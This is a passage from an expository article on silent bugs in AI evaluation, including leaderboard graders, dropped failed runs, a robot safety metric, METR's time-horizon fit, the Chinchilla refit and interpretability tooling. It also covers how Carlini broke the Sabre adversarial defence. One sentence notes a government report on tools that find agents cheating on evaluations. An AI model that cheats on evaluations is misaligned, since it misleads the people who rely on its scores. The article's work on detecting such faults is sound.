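Harnesses also wrap each message in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) discovered through an error in another experiment that a trivial change to this template sharply altered refusals in most of the open models they tested (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*). A slightly wrong template may therefore produce a refusal rate that doesn't apply to the model as people use it.

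Some parser errors hardly matter. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of risky behaviour in agents, reports that 20 of its tasks expected answers in a format that no model used. Correcting this changed 39 of 600 scores but did not change the models' ranking on any risk.

They had saved the replies, so they could make the correction without running any model again. Answer options missing from the prompt take more work to repair. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) points out that a corrected grader can rescore old replies, but correcting the prompt changes the question, so new replies are needed.

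### An agent graded half the time

The developers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, built a shared harness partly to avoid common coding errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited HAL and τ²-bench, a leaderboard for customer-service agents, using only published files and without running any agents.

HAL tested nine models on TAU-bench Airline in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and Generalist, meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks (out of 50) whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

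TAU-bench runs its grader only when an episode formally ends. An episode ends when the agent calls an ending tool, such as a transfer to a human employee, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist agent often finished its work, sent the customer a closing message and exited. Usually no stop marker followed, so the grader never ran and the harness recorded a failure. The grader ran in 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

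Liu graded the remaining episodes by replaying the agents' own actions in the same version of the benchmark and applying its own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while no model's Tool-Calling score moved by more than 2.5 points. The 13-point gap closed to a tie. These four models show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist as published | Generalist with every episode graded |
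|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but most of the differences are now a few points, which is too small to establish with 40 to 82 episodes per model.

Leaving the ungraded episodes out of the average would have overestimated the pass rate instead of underestimating it. If all the passes in the 0.30 score came from the 51% of episodes that were graded, the pass rate among those episodes was 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59. That is well above the corrected 0.43 because the ungraded episodes passed only about 27% of the time when Liu graded them.

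Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks whose reference solution only looks up information. On these tasks, TAU-bench passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. This validation problem benefits both scaffolds. An idle agent fails tasks that require a database change, and on those the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That increase consists of 23 episodes in which the agent had made the required change but the harness had recorded a failure.

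### Doubled costs and borrowed actions

HAL also reports the cost of each run. Its logging software recorded many model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the call inside it, and the harness added the usage from both records. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double their true usage and 46 had the correct total. Because the error didn't affect every run, it distorted the comparison between agents, making some look twice as expensive as others for no reason. The leaderboard listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98 when the real cost was $74.99, and either is a believable price for 50 airline tasks.

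HAL's developers had removed such duplicates when they prepared transcripts for their own analysis. The code for the cost column didn't include that step.

The third HAL error was in the trajectories. TAU-bench's grader works out what the database should look like at the end of a task by replaying the reference solution in the same simulated environment that the agent used. The environment adds every action to a list, and HAL stored this list as the agent's actions. Liu found actions by the grader in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, but the file showed it carrying out the complete correct solution.

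Liu confirmed this by replaying the records. The stored actions reproduced the recorded reward in 70% of the records tested, and removing the grader's actions raised that share to 92%. Anyone who searches such trajectories for dangerous actions, or trains a model on them, is partly using actions that came from the grader.

### New graders for old records

τ²-bench lets researchers regrade saved trajectories with newer code, which is supposed to keep old and new results comparable. Liu did this with four versions of the grader and found three kinds of change.

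For the banking tasks, the developers had corrected the grader and announced that scores would change. The correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The new code was correct, but mixing scores from before and after the correction in one table would have produced a wrong ranking.

A new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that scores were no longer comparable. Regrading 800 saved attempts reversed 77 verdicts, some in each direction, and changed the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points.

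The telecom tasks exposed a real bug. In "solo mode" the agent works without a simulated customer, and the regrading program recognised this mode only by one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the program rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The four scores fell by 0.59 to 0.82, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which isolates the name check as the cause. The error wasn't completely silent, because the newest version printed a warning for each failed call, but the program still reported a score as usual.

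### Why code review would have missed them

Each of these faults came from two pieces of code that were reasonable separately. TAU-bench starts grading when the conversation ends, and the Generalist finishes its work, tells the customer and exits. A reviewer who read either one alone would see sensible behavior. The error exists only when the two run together, and different people wrote them at different times. For the costs, recording every call is good practice, and so is adding up every record, but the total is wrong if some records contain others.

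Liu expects many more such errors because other benchmarks and scaffolds fit together in the same way. This reasoning is based on how the errors arose in two leaderboards and provides no error rate, but finding these four took only a few days.

The audit also had a bug. Liu first counted an episode as graded only if the reference actions came at the very end of the record, which missed 73 graded Generalist episodes where the harness had added the agent's closing message after them. Liu posted a correction, and the figures here are the corrected ones. Liu also reran the grader on all 1,951 graded records and got the recorded reward every time.

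Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. By then the leaderboard carried notes saying that the costs are overstated by varying amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference actions from the trajectories. On 3 November the published costs and the archived trajectories were still unchanged. The maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied, and an outsider's fix for the telecom bug was waiting for approval. People who downloaded the trajectories before October may never see the notes, so Liu suggests putting a list of known errors in the dataset itself.

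### Failed runs that disappear

HAL counted ungraded episodes as failures. Other harnesses exclude them, and the choice can change a score as much as the unreadable replies did in the invented refusal test. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know which one was used and how many episodes it affected.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code of 50 popular projects for training or evaluating language models and agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped attempts next to the main score. The audit found seven ways in which the code hides them:

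- The reward code crashes, and the program records a zero, just as it would for a wrong answer.
- A training program discards any group of attempts that all received the same score.
- Someone interrupts a run, or it exceeds its budget, and the program never saves the attempt.
- The program averages only the attempts that reached the final step.
- One tool call fails late in a conversation, and the program throws away the earlier turns too.
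- A judge model gives an unreadable verdict, and the program replaces it with a fixed score.
- Developers build a new training set from the attempts that a faulty grader passed, which carries the fault into the next model.

FastChat, the code behind the Chatbot Arena ranking, marks unreadable verdicts as errors and leaves them out of its results. In the Verifiers library, a crash in the reward code gives an attempt a reward of zero. That zero counts toward the average reward for a group of attempts, so one crash also changes what the model learns from the other attempts in the group.

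Masters and colleagues put 11 projects in their most serious category, in which the fault changes a number that a paper would cite. The audit doesn't show how many published scores are wrong, because they chose the projects deliberately and code that can hide a failure may rarely do so in practice. They considered Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the closest to good practice. It reports errors in individual samples by default, though users can switch this off.

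Masters and colleagues also rescored saved outputs under different scoring rules. On two simple benchmarks, one of short programs and one of science questions, the choice of rule changed the score by at most 1 point. On TAU-bench tool-use trajectories, it changed the score by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were differences between published rules, so not all of them are errors.

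One proposed remedy is a "rollout card", a package published with each result. It contains the full record of every attempt, including failures, and the exact rule used to turn those records into a score. It also includes a "drops manifest", which lists whatever the rule left out. If licensing or privacy restrictions prevent some records from being published, the card lists what is missing and why.

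Complete records also let other researchers ask new questions. GAP, a safety benchmark, had released labels for both the text and the tool calls of its agents. Masters and colleagues found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%). However, a card can be no more accurate than the records in it. HAL published its trajectories in full, but they recorded the grader's actions as the agent's.

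### A safety score that penalised success

A fault in VLA-Arena, a benchmark for models that control robots, reversed a safety ranking. The benchmark gives each model a safety cost that rises when the robot hits things or knocks them over. Penghao Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, ran the benchmark's grader on a robot that never moved. The released version of the grader reported a fall in 87% of the trials with teapots and in all 1,950 trials with one group of stationary objects. A newer version reported none in 5,720 trials.

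The released grader detected falls by comparing each object's position with a stored one, which was often wrong. In one set of tasks, the program stored the positions before rearranging the scene. In another, the stored position was about 7 centimetres too high, so an object resting on the table seemed to have dropped. The grader also penalized falls only if the robot completed its task, so more capable robots received more false penalties.

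Jiang scored the same recordings of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with both versions of the grader. The released version gave π0 a higher safety cost than SmolVLA (6.4 against 3.9), but the newer version reversed the order (1.1 against 15.3). Jiang doesn't accept either order as a true safety ranking, partly because the versions also differ in other ways. Without the penalty for falls, the released version showed almost no difference between the models.

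The published numbers for 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries are consistent with the faulty version, though this doesn't prove that each entry used it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had argued that broken safety tests make models look safer by default, but this one made good models look dangerous.

### The Sabre defence

In an older case, the fault was in an attack. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Sabre, a defence against such inputs accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, filtered each input before classifying it. According to its paper, the best attacks on a standard set of small images succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

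Researchers measure such a defence by attacking it. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, then move the pixels in the direction that raises it, within a fixed limit. If the code computes that direction wrongly, the attack fails and the defence looks strong.

Sabre's evaluation code replaced the gradient of the filter with a crude estimate. This is normal for filters that have no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed the one line that made the replacement. Accuracy under attack then fell to 0%, except on a set of handwritten digits, where it fell below 5%, and then to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7.

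Two of Sabre's published results should have raised suspicion. Its accuracy was about 93% when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. On speech recordings, it was more accurate under attack (96%) than without one (84%). Sabre's developers answered that it filters noisier inputs more strongly, and that an attack may fail to find a damaging change that exists. The second point is correct, but it means the test measured the weakness of the attack.

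The developers also said they included the replacement to make sure a gradient was available. If so, the line was deliberate and arguably a flaw of method more than a slip. But their paper described the filter as fully differentiable, meaning it already had a gradient, so the code didn't match the description.

The developers accepted Carlini's first result and released three more versions by 4 June 2024. The second version rounded the pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed away from successful attacks. Carlini bypassed it and reached a 100% success rate on the small images, using a model trained with the developers' code. On the digits, with every pixel rounded to black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but an older defence that only rounded pixels had limited its success rate to 13%.

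The third version's rounding gave the attack no gradient to follow, so accuracy appeared to be 90%. When Carlini ignored the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%. In the fourth version, the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy dropped to 4%, worse than guessing. Carlini sent the altered images to the developers, but they were unwilling to check them, and the account ends there.

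### Checks on a grader

The easiest check is to report the graded fraction, the share of attempts that reached the grader. If the leaderboard had shown "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", readers would have known that the Generalist's real accuracy could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79. The graded fraction would also reveal attempts that a harness drops because of a crash or an unreadable verdict. It would not have helped with the telecom files, because the grader ran on all of them.

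A second check is to run agents whose scores are known beforehand. A known-pass agent is a script that carries out the reference solution, and it should score 100%. It has to run in the same scaffold as the real agent. A script that changed the right booking and then signed off like the Generalist would usually have scored zero, but in the Tool-Calling scaffold it would have passed without revealing the problem.

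Suspiciously low scores for systems that should work deserve the same attention. *Faster and Better?* (2026) describes a robot benchmark on which fixing bugs raised the standard model's score from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first.

A known-fail agent does nothing, or does the wrong thing, and should score accordingly. Jiang's motionless robot is one example, and it should never be penalised for a fall. On TAU-bench, an idle agent would pass the tasks that only require looking things up. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, recommends reporting the score of a do-nothing baseline before any model's score. The wording chosen for its questions had given away the right answer, so a program with no understanding could have scored perfectly. For Sabre, the known-fail case is an attack that is allowed to turn every picture grey, and the attack is broken if the defence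 survives it.

Regrading by separate code means writing a second grader and running it on the saved records. This is a differential test, and Liu used it to find the HAL errors. Checking the costs takes one division. If the total over all logged calls is exactly twice the total over the outermost ones, the code is counting calls twice. But a second grader can't correct errors made before the record was saved. It would still have given Gringras's models 0% for "unknown", because the options were never in the prompt. It would also treat the grader's actions as the agent's unless each action were labeled with its source, as Liu recommends.

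Pinning the grader version means publishing, with every score, the exact version of the code and task data that produced it. This shows which scores an error affects, though it doesn't detect the error. With pinned versions, VLA-Arena's users could have found out which entries to distrust without Jiang's investigation. For regrading, Liu adds that the program should list every verdict that changed and stop if too many replayed tool calls return different results from the originals. The stopping rule would have halted the telecom regrade before it produced a score.

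Reading transcripts catches faults that nobody thought to test for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts from its own tests. The researchers had told the agents to call a tool in every turn, but two agents did so less than half the time. Software can do part of the reading. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes AI tools that helped its staff find cases of agents cheating.

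Reading one prompt would have revealed Gringras's missing answer options. The Generalist's ungraded successes would have taken longer to find. In 23 of its 613 records, about 4%, the agent made the required change but got no credit, so a reader would need a random sample of about 80 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The reader would also have to check the recorded score, because the transcript alone shows only that the agent did the task.

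## Statistical code: when correct scores give a wrong conclusion

Even when every attempt is graded correctly, a study needs statistical code to turn thousands of passes and failures into a summary figure. One of the most quoted figures in AI safety is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

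### The time horizon

A time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human working time. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing them. For the 29% of tasks without a usable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each agent attempts each task several times. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, about four minutes for GPT-4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

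To find that length, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives

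80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

If *h* is 12 hours, a β of 0.7 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.7 hours, and a β of 0.6 gives about 1.2 hours. The second case is close to METR's corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6, its top model in March 2026. METR (2026) notes that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers.

### A penalty on steep curves

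METR meant to choose *h* and β by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026 its program instead maximised

*C* × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²,

with *C* set to 10. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability, and the weights stop large groups of similar tasks from dominating. The β² term is a penalty that grows with steepness, so the program settled on a curve that was slightly too flat for the data.

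A flatter curve still has to pass near most of the data, so it pivots around a point there. In an invented example, a strong model's results fix its success rate at two thirds on four-hour tasks. Both horizons then depend on β:

| | β = 0.7 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 10.8 hours | 12.7 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |

Flattening the curve raises the 50% horizon by 18% and lowers the 80% horizon by 15%. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon and most results are failures, so the curve pivots at a task length above the horizon, and flattening it lowers the 50% horizon instead. The penalty therefore made strong models look stronger and weak ones weaker, which slightly exaggerated the progress between them.

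The website Aigazine had reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 before the correction. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, 17% lower. The program still contains the penalty, but METR has set *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

### The error in proportion

METR also tested how much other decisions and uncertainties affect the 50% horizon, and several had larger effects than the mistake.

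| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
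| Choosing different tasks | Often a factor of two either way |

METR's confidence intervals already reflect the last of these. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate before the correction was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In The Transcript Desk's interview *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's David Rein called a 30% difference relatively small compared with the effect of using a slightly different set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a 20% cut in a horizon equals roughly two months of progress.

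The penalty was still worth fixing because it pushed all the strongest models in the same direction, and the intervals did not account for it.

In one experiment, METR altered the records so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If the predicted chance is 99.9%, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, whereas a pass lowers it by only 0.001. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Similarly, a broken tool that made a strong model fail some trivial tasks could raise its 50% horizon.

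### Mistake or modelling choice

Statisticians often add a penalty deliberately, to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce. METR calls its own penalty a "modelling mistake", and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the fix as "a modelling error correction". METR doesn't explain in either place how the penalty got into the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an implementation error or a flaw in the method.

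METR's later tests make the case less clear-cut. Pulling every model's slope towards zero had little justification, but pulling the slopes towards their average gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fit than using no penalty. Predictions improved as METR made this pull stronger, and they were best when all models had the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) repeated the comparison with their own code in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and the shared slope performed best on 11 of 12 measures.

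An implementation error has one correct repair, so the new figures should replace the old ones, but a modelling choice has several defensible alternatives, and readers need the results under each. Keeping the two separate also guards against abuse, because a team that can relabel a choice as an error after seeing the results can keep "correcting" its analysis until it likes the answer. METR gives little reason to suspect this, since its correction lowered its most striking numbers and most of the alternatives it published lower them further.

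### Replies cut off in one arm

Correct statistical code can still give a false result if an earlier fault has removed data mainly from one arm of a comparison. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) describes such a case. The study planted errors in five Python programs and had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests to catch them. A critic model then saw which errors the tests had missed and wrote more tests. The critic was Claude Sonnet 5 again in one arm and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in the other, to find out whether a critic from a different company would catch more errors.

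Both arms faced the same planted errors, so the analysis used only those that one arm caught and the other missed. If the arms are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss, and the chance that all *n* of them favour the same arm is

*p* = 2 × (1/2)^*n*.

The first analysis found 217 such errors, and the GPT arm caught every one. That gives a *p* of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which seems to rule out chance.

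The code had limited replies to 16,000 tokens, but only for Claude. Claude's replies as a critic were much longer than GPT's, and the limit cut some of them off. The program rejected these with a note that suggested some other cause, and counted them as catching no errors. In the corrected analysis, only five one-sided errors remained, again all in GPT's favour, so *p* was 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

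The correction left open whether the two critics were equally good. Of the original 217 errors, 32 came from one program, where the difference disappeared after Otterson raised the token limit and reran the Claude arm. The other 185 came from a program that Otterson had to leave out because four reruns failed for an unrelated reason. In a second experiment, where both critics started from identical tests, GPT caught about 18 percentage points more of the remaining errors. But 39 of its 66 extra catches came from a single case in which a Claude reply hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens.

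Otterson had fixed the hypotheses in advance and kept records from which anyone could recompute every number. Automatic checks had already caught several other faults but missed this one, because rejected replies are ordinary in such a study. Only a final, deliberately hostile review of the finished analysis found it, by examining why those particular replies kept failing. The program now records any Claude reply that reaches the length limit as truncated. It has no such check for GPT, because the code sets no limit there, and Otterson warns that a cut-off on OpenAI's side would still go unnoticed.

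A larger sample makes this kind of fault worse. Suppose two models both succeed 60% of the time, but the harness loses a fifth of one model's attempts and counts them as failures. That model's score drops to 48%. With 100 attempts per model, the 12-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000, it is more than five standard errors and would be significant under almost any statistical test. Safety researchers run this risk whenever they compare a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly.

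### The Chinchilla refit

An older case involved a fitting program that stopped too early. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. One of their three methods fitted the formula

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the program finds the other five values. (This β has nothing to do with METR's.)

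The program measured the formula's error in predicting each model's loss, then averaged these errors instead of summing them. The average and the sum are smallest at the same parameter values, but averaging over 400 models makes every improvement 400 times smaller. Such programs stop when further improvement becomes very small, so this one stopped before it reached the best fit.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the problem without the original data. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. One clue was that the published result was far too precise. For the exponent that says how model size should grow with computing power, Hoffmann's team had given an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. The new interval was about 50 times wider. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of training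 runs, so the published precision would have required about

50² × 240 = 600,000 runs.

Hoffmann's team had estimated the uncertainty of its fit by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. Each refit also stopped early, close to where it started, so they all gave nearly the same answer. The bug therefore made the fit wrong and also made it look extremely certain. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause.

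The faulty fit implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight. Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio the team had used for its own model, Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit also gave about 20, so the correction removed the contradiction between the methods and did not change the paper's main advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that advice robust too.

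Fixing the bug did not make such fits reliable in general. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard procedure to four published datasets and found that it missed the best achievable fit by 2% to 180%. They also constructed an example in which a correct program could return either of two fits, both within 1% of the best, whose estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75.

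### Tests for an analysis

Simulated data can provide a test oracle for statistical code, which real data lack. To test METR's program, a researcher could choose *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.7, use the formula to generate passes and failures on the same tasks, and run the usual analysis. On average, the estimates should be close to the chosen values. If single estimates of *h* vary by a factor of two in either direction, one simulated dataset is weak evidence, but the average estimate from 100 datasets is accurate to about 7%, which is enough to detect a bias of 18%.

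This parameter recovery test would probably have caught the Chinchilla bug as well, because the program would have returned estimates near its starting point whatever the true values were. The test can also check the error bars, since about 95 of every 100 intervals at the 95% level should contain the true value. But it can't show that the formula itself is wrong, because the simulated data are generated from that formula.

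A second, independent fit to the real data is a check that doesn't require knowing the true answer. If two programs use the same data, formula and criterion, the one with the better value of the criterion has the better fit. On the 240 recovered points, Besiroglu and colleagues' parameter values had a log-likelihood 42 units higher than the original ones, even after they undid some careless rounding in the original paper. This was strong evidence that the original program had stopped before reaching the best fit. Like any differential test, this check would miss a mistake that both programs share, such as an unwanted penalty, so a reimplementation is safer than a copy.

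The second team may also learn something about the method. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty relates to the time it takes humans, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They did not dispute the exponential trend.

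The best check for missing data is to count the planned, completed, rejected and truncated attempts in each arm before anyone looks at the scores. In Otterson's first experiment, this count would have shown several rejected replies in the Claude arm, including two of exactly 16,000 tokens.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels showing which arm produced each result and then rerun the analysis. With random labels, a result should pass the 5% threshold only about 5% of the time. The shuffling has to match how the data were produced. If Otterson had swapped the arms separately for each of the 217 planted errors, the analysis would have passed this check. But the errors came from only two programs, and whatever goes wrong in a run affects all the errors in that program. Swapping the arms for whole programs allows four arrangements, with splits of 217–0, 185–32, 32–185 and 0–217, and all four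 give a very small *p*. The analysis had treated two programs as 217 independent pieces of evidence, a weakness that Otterson acknowledges. Shuffling would not have revealed the token limit, because it spreads the lost replies across both arms.

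## Interpretability code: when no one knows the right answer

Behavioural tests record what a model does, while interpretability researchers look inside it for the reason. For example, they might check whether a model that gives a false answer has the true one in its activations. Nobody knows in advance what those activations should contain, so a researcher who reads the wrong activations may get no warning.

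### Reading activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, adds its own contribution and passes the list on. GPT-2 Small, a favourite of interpretability researchers, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, so for a 20-token prompt the layer outputs alone come to

12 × 20 × 768 = 184,320 numbers.

To read activations, a researcher attaches a hook, which is code that copies these numbers while the model runs, and then selects a layer and a token position. The researcher often then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something from the copied numbers, such as whether a statement is true.

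Reading the wrong layer rarely gives an absurd result. Because each layer only adds to the numbers it receives, neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations. If the program counts layers from 0 and the researcher counts from 1, the probe will probably be only a little better or worse than it would be on the intended layer.

It is easiest to read activations from the wrong token position when prompts are processed in batches. All prompts in a batch must have the same length, so the code adds filler tokens, called padding, to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, the "last token" of a short prompt is a padding token. Its activations may still carry some information about the text before it, so a probe can work on them, but less well.

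Padding on the left avoids this, but then the model has to ignore the filler and number the real tokens correctly. The user report *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* shows a left-padded sentence that gave different activations under different versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library. louislichen reports in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel* that a Llama model gave different results when prompts were run in a batch than when they were run one at a time. A proposed fix to the underlying library helped, but the difference came back in the replacement model, a version of the network in which an easier-to-read approximation replaces some of its parts.

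Many models also expect a special token at the start of every text. Version 2.11.0 of TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, stopped adding this token by default for the Qwen models, according to its release notes (*Releases*). After the update, a script that relied on the default would read different activations, and any fixed position in the script would refer to one token later in the text.

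Two other mistakes change the numbers themselves. Some libraries rewrite a model's weights to make them easier to analyse, for instance by merging a layer norm's scaling into the next layer. This changes some of the model's intermediate values but not its answers. Low precision can also erase small differences. For example, bfloat16, a common number format, stores both 100.1 and 100.2 as 100.

### Copies and originals

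*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) explains that researchers have had to choose between two kinds of library. TransformerLens traditionally rewrote each type of model from scratch, which gave every part a consistent name but could introduce small differences from the original. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code, so its numbers match the original model's, but the names vary between models and an update can change what the code returns.

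According to the release notes for TransformerLens 2.10.0, the update "greatly improves model implementation accuracy", which implies that earlier users studied less accurate copies of the models. The new recommended route in version 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's raw weights so that outputs and activations match those of the original model.

Version 4.54 of Transformers caused the problem with original code. In earlier versions, a layer in a Llama or Qwen model returned a bundle whose first item was the table of activations, so researchers' code took the first item. From version 4.54, the layer returned the table itself, so the same code took only the activations for the first prompt in the batch.

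Suppose an experiment adds a vector to the activations of 32 prompts to make the model more honest. After the update, the same line of code would alter only the first prompt. The measured average effect would be about 1/32 of its true size, and the researchers might report that the technique doesn't work.

Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in "many interpretability experiments", but does not name or count them. The nnterp library runs automatic tests whenever it loads a model, and these caught the problem on the first day.

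### Activation patching

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by changing the activations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves:

effect = (patched score − second score) / (first score − second score).

In an invented example, the two prompts are "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Louvre is in the city of", and the score measures how strongly the model's output favors "Rome" over "Paris". The first prompt scores 4 and the second scores −4. If copying the activation at the landmark's name from the first prompt into the second raises the second score to 2, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75% of the gap between the original scores. The researcher would conclude that most of the relevant information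 passes through that activation.

The code can easily copy an activation to the wrong position. If "Colosseum" takes three tokens and "Louvre" takes two, every word after the name is one position later in the "Colosseum" prompt. A program that matches positions by number would then put one word's activation where another's belongs.

A hook may also change a temporary copy of the activations instead of the ones the model uses. The measured effect is then 0% wherever the researcher intervenes, which looks like evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

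### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a combination of a few features, each of which may have a meaning that people can recognise. It computes

features = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

reconstruction = *W*₂ × features + *b*₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise

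(size of *x* − reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the features).

The second term, whose strength λ the researcher chooses, pushes most features to zero. A typical small autoencoder turns 512 activations into several thousand features, of which perhaps a hundred are active at once. A person or a language model then reads the texts that most strongly activate each feature and names it.

Any mistake in reading the activations carries over into the features, and training introduces more. Some features never activate, so they receive no gradient and can't improve. Anthropic used a technique called "ghost grads" to give these dead features an artificial gradient. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that a bug had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so anyone choosing between the two versions by loss would have kept the faulty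 one. A later Anthropic training recipe, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, left out ghost grads because fewer than 1% of features ended up dead.

Measurements of a finished autoencoder can be wrong too. StefanHex, in *StefanHex's Shortform*, compared autoencoders with k-means clustering, a much cruder method that sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. The comparison used explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction preserves. Clustering seemed to reach 90%, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active features could match. This cast doubt on the view that good reconstruction is a sign that autoencoders have found real structure.

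Another researcher tried to reproduce the figure and got 60%, or 72% with StefanHex's formula. StefanHex had defined explained variance differently from the source of the autoencoder figures. With the same definition for both, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than better ones. StefanHex now considers the result evidence neither for nor against autoencoders. StefanHex had posted this weekend experiment on a forum with its code, and the readers who checked it in effect performed a differential test.

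### A cleaner diagram than the truth

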